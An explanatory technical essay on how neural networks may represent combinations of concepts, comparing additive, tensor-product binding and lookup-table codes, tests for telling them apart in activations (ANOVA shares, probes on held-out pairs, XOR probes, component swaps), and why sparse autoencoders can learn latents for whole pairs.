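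Slot matrices are a special case of this formula. Let W₁ and W₂ be the parts of W that act on the first and second columns of the grid. The circle role, (1, 0), uses only the first column, so binding a colour to the circle multiplies the colour by W₁. The square role, (1, 1), uses both columns, so its slot matrix is W₁ + W₂. If the roles are *one-hot* vectors (a single 1 and otherwise zeros), each role has its own slot matrix, unrelated to the others.

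### One neuron per pair as a tensor product

*Conjunctive coding* is an older technique in which units stand for combinations. Smolensky shows that it fits into his scheme if an element's neighbour defines its role. The letter pair "ab" then becomes a single binding, in which *a* fills the role "followed by b".

The choice of roles matters when a network has to hold several pairs. Under positional roles, "ab" and "cd" together contain *a* and *c* in first place and *b* and *d* in second place. "ad" and "cb" together contain the same bindings, so positional roles can't distinguish the two sets. Neighbour roles can, because only the first set contains "a followed by b" and "c followed by d". The colour example above used roles of this kind, as "red" filled a role defined by the circle. Tensor products therefore don't solve the binding problem if the roles leave out the relation in question.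 Neighbour roles can also be ambiguous. If each letter's role is defined by both of its neighbours, "aaa" and "aaaa" contain the same kinds of binding.

If the colours and shapes of the grid all have one-hot vectors with four entries, the tensor product of a colour and a shape has 16 entries, exactly one of which is 1. This is Thorpe's local code, with one neuron per pair. The most familiar lookup table is therefore a tensor product of one-hot vectors. Smolensky lists its drawbacks in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*: it needs a unit for every combination of element and position, and most of these units are inactive; the number of positions is strictly limited; and similar structures don't get similar vectors.

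When concepts share vector entries that stand for features, each unit represents a conjunction of features instead of a whole pair of concepts. For example, if red and yellow share an entry for "warm", and circle and another shape share one for "round", the product of those two entries is a unit for warm, round things.

Many early models used on-off units, so a unit shared by two active bindings stays at 1, whereas ordinary addition would give 2. Smolensky says that describing those models exactly requires tensor products in which 1 + 1 = 1.

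### How a binding code can imitate any table

The formula W(*f* ⊗ *r*) + *b* can reproduce any 16 pair vectors on the 4×4 grid, even though it appears compositional because it has one vector per colour, one per shape and a single rule for all pairs.

If the colours and shapes again have one-hot vectors and *b* is zero, the tensor product for red square has its single 1 in first place, so multiplying it by W returns the first column of W. Red circle returns the second column, and so on up to yellow star, which returns the sixteenth. If the 16 columns hold the 16 vectors of a lookup table, W gives the same outputs as the table, and the component vectors only select the column.

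If each pair vector has 16 entries, a table contains 16 × 16 = 256 numbers. The binding code has 256 parameters in *W* and another 16 in *b*, so it has more parameters than the table it is supposed to simplify.

Tensor products can still act as a lookup table when the colour and shape vectors aren't one-hot, though this is harder to see. If the four colour vectors are linearly independent and the four shape vectors are too, so are their 16 tensor products. Some matrix therefore converts these products into the 16 one-hot vectors, and W can absorb that matrix. Smolensky points out more generally that, with a few qualifications, local and distributed versions of a representation behave identically in a network that computes only weighted sums. Nonlinear units break this equivalence, and damage to individual units affects the two versions differently.

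If we leave out yellow star and fit the formula to the other 15 pairs using one-hot components, those pairs determine 15 columns of W and leave the column for yellow star free. The fitting program will still return a vector for yellow star, but that vector depends on the program's starting values or its bias toward small weights, not on the 15 pairs. McCoy and colleagues recognise that such a fit can store each filler-role pair as an indivisible unit, so they also test their fits on withheld combinations.

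They also argue that language models are unlikely to store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" independently, because the vocabulary of such concepts would be enormous. This argument is weaker than the evidence from the withheld combinations, because superposition can pack a very large table into relatively few dimensions.

### Components that share dimensions

The formula starts to constrain unseen pairs if the component vectors have fewer dimensions than there are concepts. Let the colours be red (1, 0), green (0, 1), blue (1, 1) and yellow (1, −1), and give square, circle, triangle and star the same four vectors in that order. The tensor products now have four entries, so W has only four columns. With *b* at zero, these columns are the vectors for red square (P), red circle (Q), green square (S) and green circle (T). They can be anything, but they determine the rest:

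| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | P | Q | P + Q | P − Q |
| **green** | S | T | S + T | S − T |
| **blue** | P + S | Q + T | P + Q + S + T | P − Q + S − T |
| **yellow** | P − S | Q − T | P + Q − S − T | P − Q − S + T |

If the network's vector for yellow star differs from P − Q − S + T, no choice of W will make the code fit. This constraint remains even if the component vectors are fitted too. As long as P, Q, S and T are linearly independent, yellow square determines the vector for yellow and red star determines the vector for star, and together these determine the prediction for yellow star. For pair vectors with 16 entries, this code has at most 96 adjustable numbers, including *b* and the component vectors, compared with 256 for the table.

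It also distinguishes the two original scenes. The red square and blue circle add up to P + Q + T, while the red circle and blue square add up to P + Q + S. The two sums are equal only if S = T.

This encoding introduces a new kind of ambiguity. The vectors for a red square and a green square add up to P + S, which is also the vector for one blue square. One-hot components would have avoided this, because their 16 tensor products are independent and every collection of objects has its own sum. That independence also lets W act as a lookup table.

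A network can avoid this dilemma if only one of the two sets of vectors is independent, because recovering the fillers exactly requires independent roles but not independent fillers. For example, a network might have two roles, subject and object, and 10,000 words whose vectors have 500 entries. The slot matrix for objects has 500 columns, so 500 independent words determine it, and the matrix then determines the vectors for the other 9,500 words as objects. A binding code can therefore yield thousands of testable predictions about a large vocabulary, even though the same formula yields none about a 4×4 grid with four-dimensional components.

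### Restricting the map

Restricting W also rules out arbitrary tables. Suppose we append a constant entry of 1 to every colour vector and every shape vector. Their tensor product then contains the colour's entries, the shape's entries, and all the products of the two. An additive code is the special case in which the weights on these products, which make up most of W, are zero. With nonzero weights on the products, the code can record binding.

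Another restriction is to keep only the diagonal of the grid, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Here is a small case with entries of 1 and −1. Let red be (1, 1, 1, −1), blue (1, 1, −1, 1), square (−1, 1, 1, 1) and circle (−1, −1, 1, −1). The pair vectors are

- red square (−1, 1, 1, −1)
- red circle (−1, −1, 1, 1)
- blue square (−1, 1, −1, 1)
- blue circle (−1, −1, −1, −1)

All four vectors are orthogonal, as they would be in a one-neuron-per-pair table. Adding red circle and blue square and subtracting red square predicts (−1, −1, −1, 3) for blue circle, which is wrong in the last entry. Multiplying the same three vectors entry by entry gives the correct vector, (−1, −1, −1, −1), so these three pairs do predict the fourth under this rule.

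In *Learning and generalization of compositional descriptions of visual scenes*, Frady, Kent and colleagues (2023) used this kind of code for images of coloured handwritten digits. They gave each of 7 colours, 10 digits, 3 vertical positions and 3 horizontal positions a random vector of 1,000 entries. An object's vector was the product of its four component vectors, and a scene's vector was the sum of its objects' vectors. The 23 component vectors could represent 630 possible objects. The researchers then trained a network to produce the scene vector from the image.

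The network could handle scenes with four digits after training on at most three, but it could not handle a new binding. When Frady and colleagues removed every 7 in the bottom-right position from the training images, the network never reported a 7 there during testing, even though it had seen 7s elsewhere and other digits in that corner. They point out that vectors of this kind represent each combination as unique, since a red 5 has no more in common with a blue 5 than with a red 7. A compositional rule generated the targets, but for a network learning from examples they were effectively 630 unrelated entries.

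## Tests that tell the codes apart in activations

Frady and colleagues chose the rule behind their vectors, but for a trained network we must infer the rule from recorded activations. We usually start by showing the network many inputs for each pair, such as red squares of different sizes, and averaging that pair's activations. For the grid, this gives 16 measured pair vectors.

### Splitting the grid into averages and a residual

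The most direct test computes the best additive fit and measures what remains. For *m* colours and *n* shapes, with μ again the average of all the pair vectors:

- a_i is the average of the pair vectors for colour *i*, minus μ,
- b_j is the average of the pair vectors for shape *j*, minus μ,
- the interaction residual is r_ij = v_ij − μ − a_i − b_j.

The squared lengths of these parts add up exactly:

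Σ‖v_ij − μ‖² = *n* Σ‖a_i‖² + *m* Σ‖b_j‖² + Σ‖r_ij‖²

The *additive share* is the sum of the first two terms on the right divided by the left side. Statisticians call this method two-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) applies it to brain recordings, with stimulus and time in place of colour and shape. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) similarly splits a transformer's vectors into position and context parts.

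Here are the activations of one neuron for all 16 pairs:

| | square | circle | triangle | star | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 17 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| **green** | 11 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| **blue** | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| **yellow** | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| **average** | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The overall average is 10. Red averages 13 and square averages 12, so red has the value 13 − 10 = 3 and square has 12 − 10 = 2. The additive fit for red square is 10 + 3 + 2 = 15, which leaves a residual of 2. Green circle also has a residual of 2, red circle and green square have −2, and the other twelve pairs have 0. In the sum of squares, colours account for 80, shapes for 40 and residuals for 16, so the additive share is 120/136, or 88%.

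Unrelated numbers would also score well above zero. After we subtract the average, a neuron's 16 values can vary in 15 dimensions, and the additive fit matches any variation in 6 of them. If the values are random, the fit captures 6/15 of the variation on average. The general chance level is

(*m* + *n* − 2)/(*mn* − 1),

which is 40% for a 4×4 grid, 18% for 10×10 and 2% for 100×100. Randomly reassigning any fixed set of 16 vectors to the 16 pairs also gives 40% on average, and repeating this many times shows how far a share can stray from 40% by luck. To put the chance level at zero, we can subtract it and rescale. The neuron above then scores (88 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 80%.

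A code with one neuron per pair scores exactly 40%. Its averages don't add up to its pair vectors, and the residuals account for the other 60% of the sum of squares.

An additive share near chance rules out an additive code but not a compositional one. The four vectors built by entry-by-entry multiplication in the previous section have an additive share of 67%, the chance level for a 2×2 grid, even though the fourth can be predicted from the other three.

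It is therefore worth checking whether the residual follows a rule of its own. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which the time between two dates, such as January 13 and March 13, equals the time between a third date, such as May 13, and a date the model must complete. The correct month, July, is the third month plus the gap between the first two. They varied all three months independently and split the last token's activation into an average, a term for each month, a residual for each pair of months and a three-way residual. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the residual for the first two months depended largely on the gap between them, so January–March and April–June had similar residuals. In a random residual, only 11 of the 121 dimensions, or 9%, would vary with the gap alone.

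### What distorts the additive share

Averages over a limited number of inputs contain noise, and more of it ends up in the residual than in the additive part because the residual has nine dimensions and the additive part has six. Suppose a perfectly additive neuron has a sum of squares of 120, and noise adds an expected squared error of 4 to each pair's average. The noise then adds 24 to the additive part and 36 to the residual, so the measured additive share is 144/180 = 80% instead of 100%. Using four times as many inputs per pair raises it to 93%. Another remedy is to compute the residuals separately from two halves of the inputs and take their inner product, because independent noise cancels on average.

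Scaling activation vectors to a fixed length, as many networks and analysis methods do, also creates residuals. In the four-entry table from the first section, the step from red to blue was (3, 0) for both squares and circles. If we scale all four vectors to length 1, the step becomes (0.48, −0.35) for squares and (0.35, −0.12) for circles. The additive share falls from 100% to 95%, though the underlying code hasn't changed.

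The scale of individual neurons matters even more, because a layer's additive share weights each neuron by its variance. Suppose one neuron encodes only colour and has a variance of 900, while 99 others hold a random table and have a combined variance of 100, of which 40 is additive. The layer's additive share is (900 + 40)/1,000 = 94%. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation first lowers it to about 41%. Both figures are correct, but the first is the additive share of the layer's total variance and the second is the average share across neurons.

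In text, a phrase such as "red square" has a separate word for each concept, and the network may carry traces of both words without combining them. Averaging the two words' vectors gives (red + square)/2, which is additive by construction. An attention layer that copies both words to a later token can have the same effect. One control uses the words in a sentence that doesn't pair them, such as "a red book on a square table". Another uses single words that combine two concepts, such as "mare" and "rooster" for sex and species.

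Arora and colleagues ran a control of this kind, keeping the months in the prompt but removing the task. The residuals for pairs of months still followed the gap between the two months, which suggests that having both words in the prompt is enough to produce this pattern. The three-way residual had followed the correct answer in later layers, but it no longer did without the task.

### Effective dimension

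Noise blurs the difference between the six dimensions of an additive code and the 15 of a lookup table, so researchers use measures that give less weight to dimensions with little variation. A common one is the *participation ratio*,

D = (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k²,

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes, the perpendicular directions that a principal component analysis finds. Six equal variances give D = 6. Sixteen unrelated random vectors in a layer of 1,000 neurons give about 14.8.

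As with a plain count of dimensions, a value of D clearly above 6 rules out an additive code, but a lower value is compatible with either code, partly because unequal variances reduce D. An additive code with a variance of 10 in each of three colour dimensions and 1 in each of three shape dimensions has D = 3.6, and a lookup table with similarly uneven variances could have the same value. The D expected by chance also depends on the width of the layer. In a layer of ten neurons, 16 unrelated random vectors give a D of only about 5.8.

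D also ignores which vector belongs to which pair, so shuffling an additive code into a lookup table leaves it unchanged.

Low dimension can still help a readout generalise, as *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates with points on a ring. If the ring lies in a plane, a linear readout that separates top from bottom on the left half also works on the right half. If a nonlinear transformation bends the ring out of the plane, the dimension rises and the readout works less well on the right half.

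### Parallel differences and probes on new combinations

A linear probe for "red" can succeed on either code if its training data includes every red pair. Randomly splitting the images into training and test sets doesn't help, because both sets will contain the same pairs, such as red circles. The probe has to be tested on pairs that were left out of its training data entirely.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call the accuracy of a linear readout on such new combinations *cross-condition generalisation performance*. On the grid, we could train a probe to separate red from blue using only squares, then test it on circles. The probe also works on circles if the code is additive, but it performs at chance if each pair has its own neuron, because the neurons it relies on are silent for circles. *Neural representational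 geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains the measure with a similar example of red and blue triangles and circles.

In the same example, their *parallelism score* is the cosine of the angle between the red-to-blue step for squares and the same step for circles. It is 1 for an additive code and close to 0 if the two steps are unrelated vectors in a wide layer.

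To see how the measures relate, take a 2×2 grid whose vectors have an adjustable residual of size *h*:

- red square (1, 1, *h*) and blue square (−1, 1, −*h*)
- red circle (1, −1, −*h*) and blue circle (−1, −1, *h*)

The last column of the table below is for a probe that must pick out red circle and blue square, the objects that are red or square but not both (the *exclusive-or* of red and square).

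| *h* | Additive share | Cosine of colour steps | Colour probe trained on squares, tested on circles | Exclusive-or probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | −0.6 | 0% | 100% |

A colour probe trained and tested on squares would score 100% in every row. The probe tested on circles is more informative, but it still scores 100% at *h* = 0.5, when the code is no longer additive, because a moderate residual can leave every circle on the correct side of the boundary. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point with a distorted square, whose corners support both generalisation and an exclusive-or readout.

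At *h* = 2, the colour probe gets every circle wrong because the step from red to blue now points more backwards than forwards. Something similar may have happened in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*. A readout trained to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right scored 73% when tested on the position of the prey the person had chosen to chase, but 32% on that of the other prey. The paper interprets the 32% as a reversed axis.

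If the pair vectors lie at random positions, accuracy on new combinations averages 50%, but a single arrangement can easily give 0% or 100%. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compared their scores with those from randomly placed points. The hippocampus study shuffled the labels instead. Shuffling labels across individual trials breaks up the clusters and can give a much narrower range around 50%, which makes an accidental arrangement look significant. The parallelism score also needs a baseline, because Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score across all ways of pairing the conditions on the two sides. With four conditions on each side, there are 24 pairings, so even random vectors will usually score above zero.

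Their recordings show how much the results of the two kinds of probe can differ. Monkeys responded to four images under two sets of rules, or contexts, which switched without warning. This made eight types of trial, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary probes could read nearly all 35 divisions from each of three brain areas. In one prefrontal area, just after an image appeared, a probe for context was about 90% accurate on the trial types it was trained on but at chance on types left out of its training.

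The researchers also tried the measures on a small network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Ordinary probes could again decode all 35 divisions of the digits, but only the probes for the two divisions the network was trained to report generalised significantly to new digits.

We can also look for parallel differences one neuron at a time. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, blue and green signalled two contexts in one set of stimuli, and pink and khaki signalled them in another. Early in training, a neuron's preference between contexts in the first set was not significantly correlated with its preference in the second (−0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37.

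### Predicting a pair left out of the fit

A probe only has to choose a side, whereas the held-out-pair test has to predict a whole vector. The simplest version uses the parallelogram rule for additive codes:

red square = red circle + green square − green circle.

For the neuron in the 4×4 table above, this predicts 12 + 11 − 14 = 9, but the true value is 17. Using blue and triangle instead gives 12 + 11 − 8 = 15. The nine such predictions for red square average 13.4, and fitting an additive code to the other 15 pairs gives the same value.

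The error of this fit, 3.6, is 16/9 times the residual of 2 that we found earlier. The same ratio holds for every pair in a complete 4×4 grid, so leaving out one pair at a time reveals nothing about additivity that the residuals don't already contain. It does change the scale. Suppose we score the fit by how much it reduces the squared error compared with guessing the average of the remaining pairs. For unrelated vectors, the expected score is

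1 − (*mn* − 1)/((*m* − 1)(*n* − 1)),

or −67% for a 4×4 grid and −22% for 10×10. A positive score is therefore easier to interpret than an additive share of, say, 50%. The neuron in the table scores 67%.

The test is more useful for comparing rules. We can fit an additive rule and a binding rule to the same pairs, then see which one better predicts the remaining pairs. Every concept must appear in at least one fitted pair, because otherwise we can't estimate its vector. If no rule predicts better than guessing the average, a lookup table is the likely explanation, though an untried rule might still work.

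Researchers sometimes count a parallelogram prediction as correct if the right vector is closest to it, after excluding the three vectors used to make it. With 16 unrelated vectors, the chance of success is about one in 13. But if all circles have similar vectors, a prediction for blue circle will be close to the circle vectors even if the colour step is random. Only three circles remain after the exclusion, so the chance of success rises to about one in three.

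Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, predicted whether a pair was present instead of predicting its vector. For the image model CLIP, they averaged the vectors of all images with a given colour or shape, scored each image by its similarity to these averages, and trained a linear model to detect a pair from the two scores. They found that concept vectors from existing extraction methods could detect single concepts well and still predict pairs poorly.

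A pure lookup table can also perform well on this task, so good performance is limited evidence of a compositional code. Suppose the code has one neuron per pair. A red square then has a similarity of 0.5 to the red average and 0.5 to the square average. The two similarities add up to 1 for red squares, 0.5 for other red objects and other squares, and 0 for everything else, so a threshold of 0.75 detects red squares perfectly.

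Stein and colleagues also found that colour averages were roughly orthogonal to shape averages, while averages of two different colours were not orthogonal. They treat this pattern as characteristic of compositional concepts. But their theorem assumes only that each pair vector is drawn from the same normal distribution, and doesn't require the vectors for red square and red circle to be similar. The one-neuron-per-pair code also has this pattern. After we subtract μ, the red and square averages are exactly orthogonal, while the red and blue averages have a cosine of −1/3.

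### The dispute over exclusive-or probes

By the diagonal argument, an additive code does not allow an exclusive-or readout. A successful exclusive-or probe therefore proves that some interaction residual exists, but researchers disagree about what else it proves.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tried to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models make exclusive-ors readable even when they have no obvious need for them, but concluded that Shah was right. Marks gave Llama 2 13B statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe could read the exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains *not*" almost perfectly. Linear probing also worked for other arbitrary combinations, such as whether a text ended in "true" or "false" and in "banana" or "shed".

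This was puzzling because probes often work on new kinds of data. If the exclusive-or varied as strongly as the two features themselves, the *h* = 1 row of the table would apply, and a probe trained with one feature held constant would fail completely once that feature changed. Marks also pointed out that *N* features have about 2^*N* exclusive-ors if we include combinations of more than two, far more than a network could plausibly represent.

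The likely answer to the first puzzle is that the residual is small. In Marks's data, the two basic features appeared among the first three principal components, but their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. Shah replied that networks would give more weight to the features they use most. He expected some exclusive-ors to be useful, particularly those involving "not", and others to be by-products. One commenter suggested that a by-product could arise when two features rely on some of the same attention heads. The heads then have less capacity for one feature when the other is present, so the network represents each feature slightly differently depending on the other. A probe can detect the exclusive-or from this difference even if it is small, as long as it is consistent.

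The result may also depend on the model or data. Another commenter tried a similar experiment on product reviews with a different model. The probes scored over 90% on the individual features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, a score that is possible even when the four combinations form a flat, additive square. The commenter had low confidence in this result.

Small data sets caused a separate problem. Marks first used 3,000 statements, 2,400 of them for training, while the activation vectors had 5,120 entries. With more entries than training statements, a probe can fit almost any training labels. Some probes then scored well below 50% on the test statements, which Marks attributed to how the data was split. If a country appears in equally many true and false statements overall, but mostly in true ones in the training set, it must appear mostly in false ones in the test set. A repeat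 with 10,000 inputs was meant to check that this problem went away.

### Pairwise ANDs in a random layer

A network can make a pair readable without having learned anything about it. Take two features, red and square, each either 0 or 1, and four ReLU neurons without biases. Each neuron has a weight of 1 or −1 for each feature, and the four neurons cover all combinations:

| Input | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, −1) | Weights (−1, 1) | Weights (−1, −1) |
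|---|---|---|---|---|
| red only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| square only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red and square | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last neurons, subtracting the middle two and halving the result gives 0 for red only, 0 for square only and 1 for both together. A linear readout can therefore compute "red AND square", even though none of the four neurons is specific to red squares. It can also compute the exclusive-or, which is red + square − 2 × (red AND square).

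A wide layer with random weights will contain neurons with all four sign patterns for every pair of features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that such a layer makes the ANDs of all pairs readable at once if few features are active at a time. Up to logarithmic factors, a number of neurons proportional to 1/ε² keeps every readout's error below ε.

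They also construct weights for the same task. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two are present. To read one pair, we average the activations of the neurons that receive both of its features. Other active features cause errors, but averaging keeps these small if few are active. If the error and the maximum number of active features are fixed, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. Using one neuron per pair would take almost 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features.

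Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain what Marks found. The evidence that random weights are the whole explanation is mixed. When Marks shuffled the weights of Llama 2, the exclusive-or probe no longer beat 75%. A commenter who tested small random networks found readable exclusive-ors only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Training therefore probably contributed to the Llama result, but the model may still have no use for the exclusive-ors. The theorems also concern very large numbers of on-off features, so we can't use them to predict how accurate such readouts would be in a particular model.

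A successful probe for "red AND square" does not show that the network stores red squares as a unit or uses the pair later. Hänni and colleagues add that even if a direction accounts for 80% of the variance, that may be weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Swapping a component

To find out what later layers use, we have to change the activations. In a component swap, we record the activation for a red circle, subtract the vector for red, add the vector for blue and let the rest of the network run. If the network builds the pair from components and uses them, it should respond as it would to a blue circle. We should compute the two colour vectors from squares, triangles and stars only, so that they contain nothing specific to circles.

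A swap can appear to work on a lookup table if we check only the colour. In the one-neuron-per-pair code, averaging over all four shapes gives a blue average of 1/4 on each blue neuron and a red average of 1/4 on each red neuron. The swap then leaves the red-circle neuron at 0.75 and raises all four blue neurons to 0.25, so red circle still dominates. Researchers often strengthen an edit that has no effect, and at four times the strength the red-circle neuron falls to 0 and all four blue neurons reach 1. The network could now output "blue", but the shape would be lost. The swap therefore needs to change the colour and preserve the shape, preferably without extra strength. Inserting the real blue-circle activation shows how well any edit at that point could work, and adding a random vector of the same length shows how much the network reacts to any disturbance.

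A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the colour along a second direction or recompute it from other tokens. Arora and colleagues measured this recovery by replacing the last token's activation with the average alone. If the network still answers correctly, it can get the information elsewhere, so we learn little from a failed swap at that layer.

A related edit tests whether the network needs the interaction residual by replacing v_ij with its additive fit, μ + a_i + b_j, and checking whether behaviour changes. In the months task, removing the residual for the first two months sharply reduced accuracy at around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way residual did so in later layers. The residuals for the other two pairs of months also closely followed the gaps between the months, but removing these residuals made almost no difference, so activations can evidently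 contain a regular pattern that is of no use to the task.

We can't infer the code from interactions in the network's behaviour alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps different subsets of features, fits the model's response as a sum of their individual effects, and measures the share of variance left unexplained. Suppose an additive code feeds a later neuron that responds only when red and square are both present. Across the four possible subsets of these two features, individual effects leave a third of the variance in that neuron's response unexplained, even though they explain all of the variance in the layer before it.

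A compositional network can also fail on new combinations. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) give the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but might mistake a blue circle for a red one because it assigns blue a very low probability. They therefore looked for separate parts in the weights. They trained networks on tasks that combine two rules, such as whether one shape is inside another and whether the two touch, then searched for a subset of weights that could apply one rule but not the other. Removing that subset should damage mainly one rule if the network computes them separately, but both equally if it has learned only whole combinations. Many of the networks showed some separation, though most did not separate the rules completely. These results are evidence about how a network computes its answer, but they don't show whether the pair vectors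 in any one layer are additive.

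## Why a sparse autoencoder can report pairs that the network composes

The tests in the previous section need labels, because we have to choose concepts such as colour and shape before we can group inputs by them. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers often look for them by training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on the model's activations. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or *latent*, has a fixed direction and an activation value that changes with the input.

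An SAE trained on the grid can have a latent that is active only for blue squares even when the network simply adds "blue" and "square". Such a latent therefore does not by itself show that the network uses a lookup table.

### The training objective

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. Their decoder rebuilds an activation vector *x* as

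x̂ = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* is the direction of latent *i*, *fᵢ* is its activation value and *b* is a constant vector. The encoder computes each *fᵢ* from *x* as a neuron would, with a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which adds up the activation values, and λ sets its weight. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activation values.

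Neither term depends on how the network computed *x* or on what its later layers do with it.

### Why one latent costs less than two

Suppose the network represents a blue square as blue + square, where the two component vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with one latent for each component reconstructs this vector perfectly with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points along the diagonal between the components also reconstructs it perfectly, but with one activation of √2, the length of the vector, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

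If all eight component vectors of the grid are at right angles, there are two perfect dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Sum of activation values |
|---|---|---|---|
| components | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| pairs | 16 | 1 | 1.41 |

The encoder can isolate a pair just as a linear readout can. With weights of √2 on the blue and square directions and a bias of −√2, the blue-square latent has the required value of √2 for a blue square and is inactive for every other object.

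An SAE with only eight latents has too few to represent each pair separately, so it does better to represent the components, whereas with 16 latents it does better to represent the pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination. A larger dictionary can therefore match the network's components less closely than a smaller one.

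Many newer SAEs replace the L1 penalty. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest activation values for each input and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. Both still favour the pair latent because it replaces two active latents with one. In a TopK SAE, this frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that pair latents can also crowd out rare concepts. For example, an SAE with three latents may have to represent two common features that often occur together and a third, rare feature. It could use one latent for each common feature alone and the third latent for their combination, leaving none for the rare feature.

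With orthogonal features of strength 1 and λ = 0.1, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the common features occur together. Omitting the rare feature raises it by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs, because the error grows by 1 and the sparsity penalty falls by 0.1. Using a latent for the combination instead of the rare feature therefore lowers the total loss if the common pair occurs more than about 15 times as often as the rare feature. A larger dictionary has room for the rare feature, but Till notes that it may use the extra latents for more combinations, such as the same two features in different proportions.

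Sparsity can also keep the latents for component concepts from activating when those concepts are present. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that when features form a hierarchy, SAEs learn latents that fail to activate in seemingly arbitrary cases, even if every underlying feature is sparse and has its own direction. For example, if a dictionary has latents for both "red" and "red square", the sparsest solution is for the "red" latent not to activate on red squares.

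### When components are sparser

Encoding pairs doesn't always reduce the number of active latents. Suppose there are two sets of nine concepts, and each input contains three from each set. A dictionary of 18 component latents then has 3 + 3 = 6 active. A dictionary of 81 pair latents has 3 × 3 = 9 active, if each latent responds whenever both its concepts are present.

More generally, an input with *p* concepts from one set and *q* from the other activates *p* + *q* latents if they represent components, or *pq* if they represent pairs. Pairs require fewer active latents only if *p* or *q* is 1, so the grid, with one colour and one shape per input, is the most favourable case for pairs.

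This comparison counts active latents, as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs do. The L1 penalty sums their values instead, so it can still favour the pairs. If the 18 component vectors are orthogonal and each active concept has strength 1, the nine pair latents need values of 0.47 each. These add up to 4.2, compared with 6 for the components.

Even when components give the sparser description, the network may not use them. Its later layers may respond to some of the 81 combinations individually, although an SAE can describe the activations with 18 latents. Training an SAE on one layer's activations provides no information about how later layers use them, so the SAE can also report components when the rest of the network uses pairs.

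### A toy network with known components

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested SAEs on networks whose input features they had chosen. The inputs had two sets of two features, such as two colours and two shapes, and the network had to compress all four features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. It placed the features of each set in opposite directions, with the two sets at right angles. For example, red could be at (1, 0), blue at (−1, 0), square at (0, 1) and circle at (0, −1).

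In the first data set, every input had one colour and one shape of equal strength. The SAEs strongly favoured diagonal directions, which represent whole pairs. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any individual component.

Commenters objected that the pairs were the natural features of this data. A red square of strength 0.5 is at (0.5, 0.5), a blue square of the same strength is at (−0.5, 0.5), and every other activation vector also lies on one of the two diagonals. The horizontal and vertical directions mattered to the researchers, but nothing in the SAE's training data singled them out. Anders agreed and withdrew the claim that these SAEs had learned composed features.

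The result from the second data set is harder to dismiss because the two strengths varied independently. The activation vectors therefore filled a square instead of lying on its diagonals, yet the SAEs learned pairs even more consistently. Points spread evenly over a square have the same variance in every direction, which contradicts one commenter's explanation that the diagonals are the square's principal directions.

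The L1 penalty explains the result better. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values of the component latents add up to 1 on average. Four diagonal latents can rebuild the same points exactly, and their values add up to √2 times the larger of the two strengths, or 0.94 on average, so the penalty is about 6% lower when the latents represent pairs.

Anders and colleagues then changed the data so that 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More of the SAEs found components, but some still learned pairs, with no clear dependence on the learning rate or λ. The penalty can't be the reason this time, because if the network arranges its features as before, the same calculation gives a lower average for component latents (0.63) than for diagonal ones (0.77). These SAEs had probably converged to a poor solution. Till had suspected the same of the first experiment, and Anders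 reported preliminary signs that SAEs with larger dictionaries got stuck less often.

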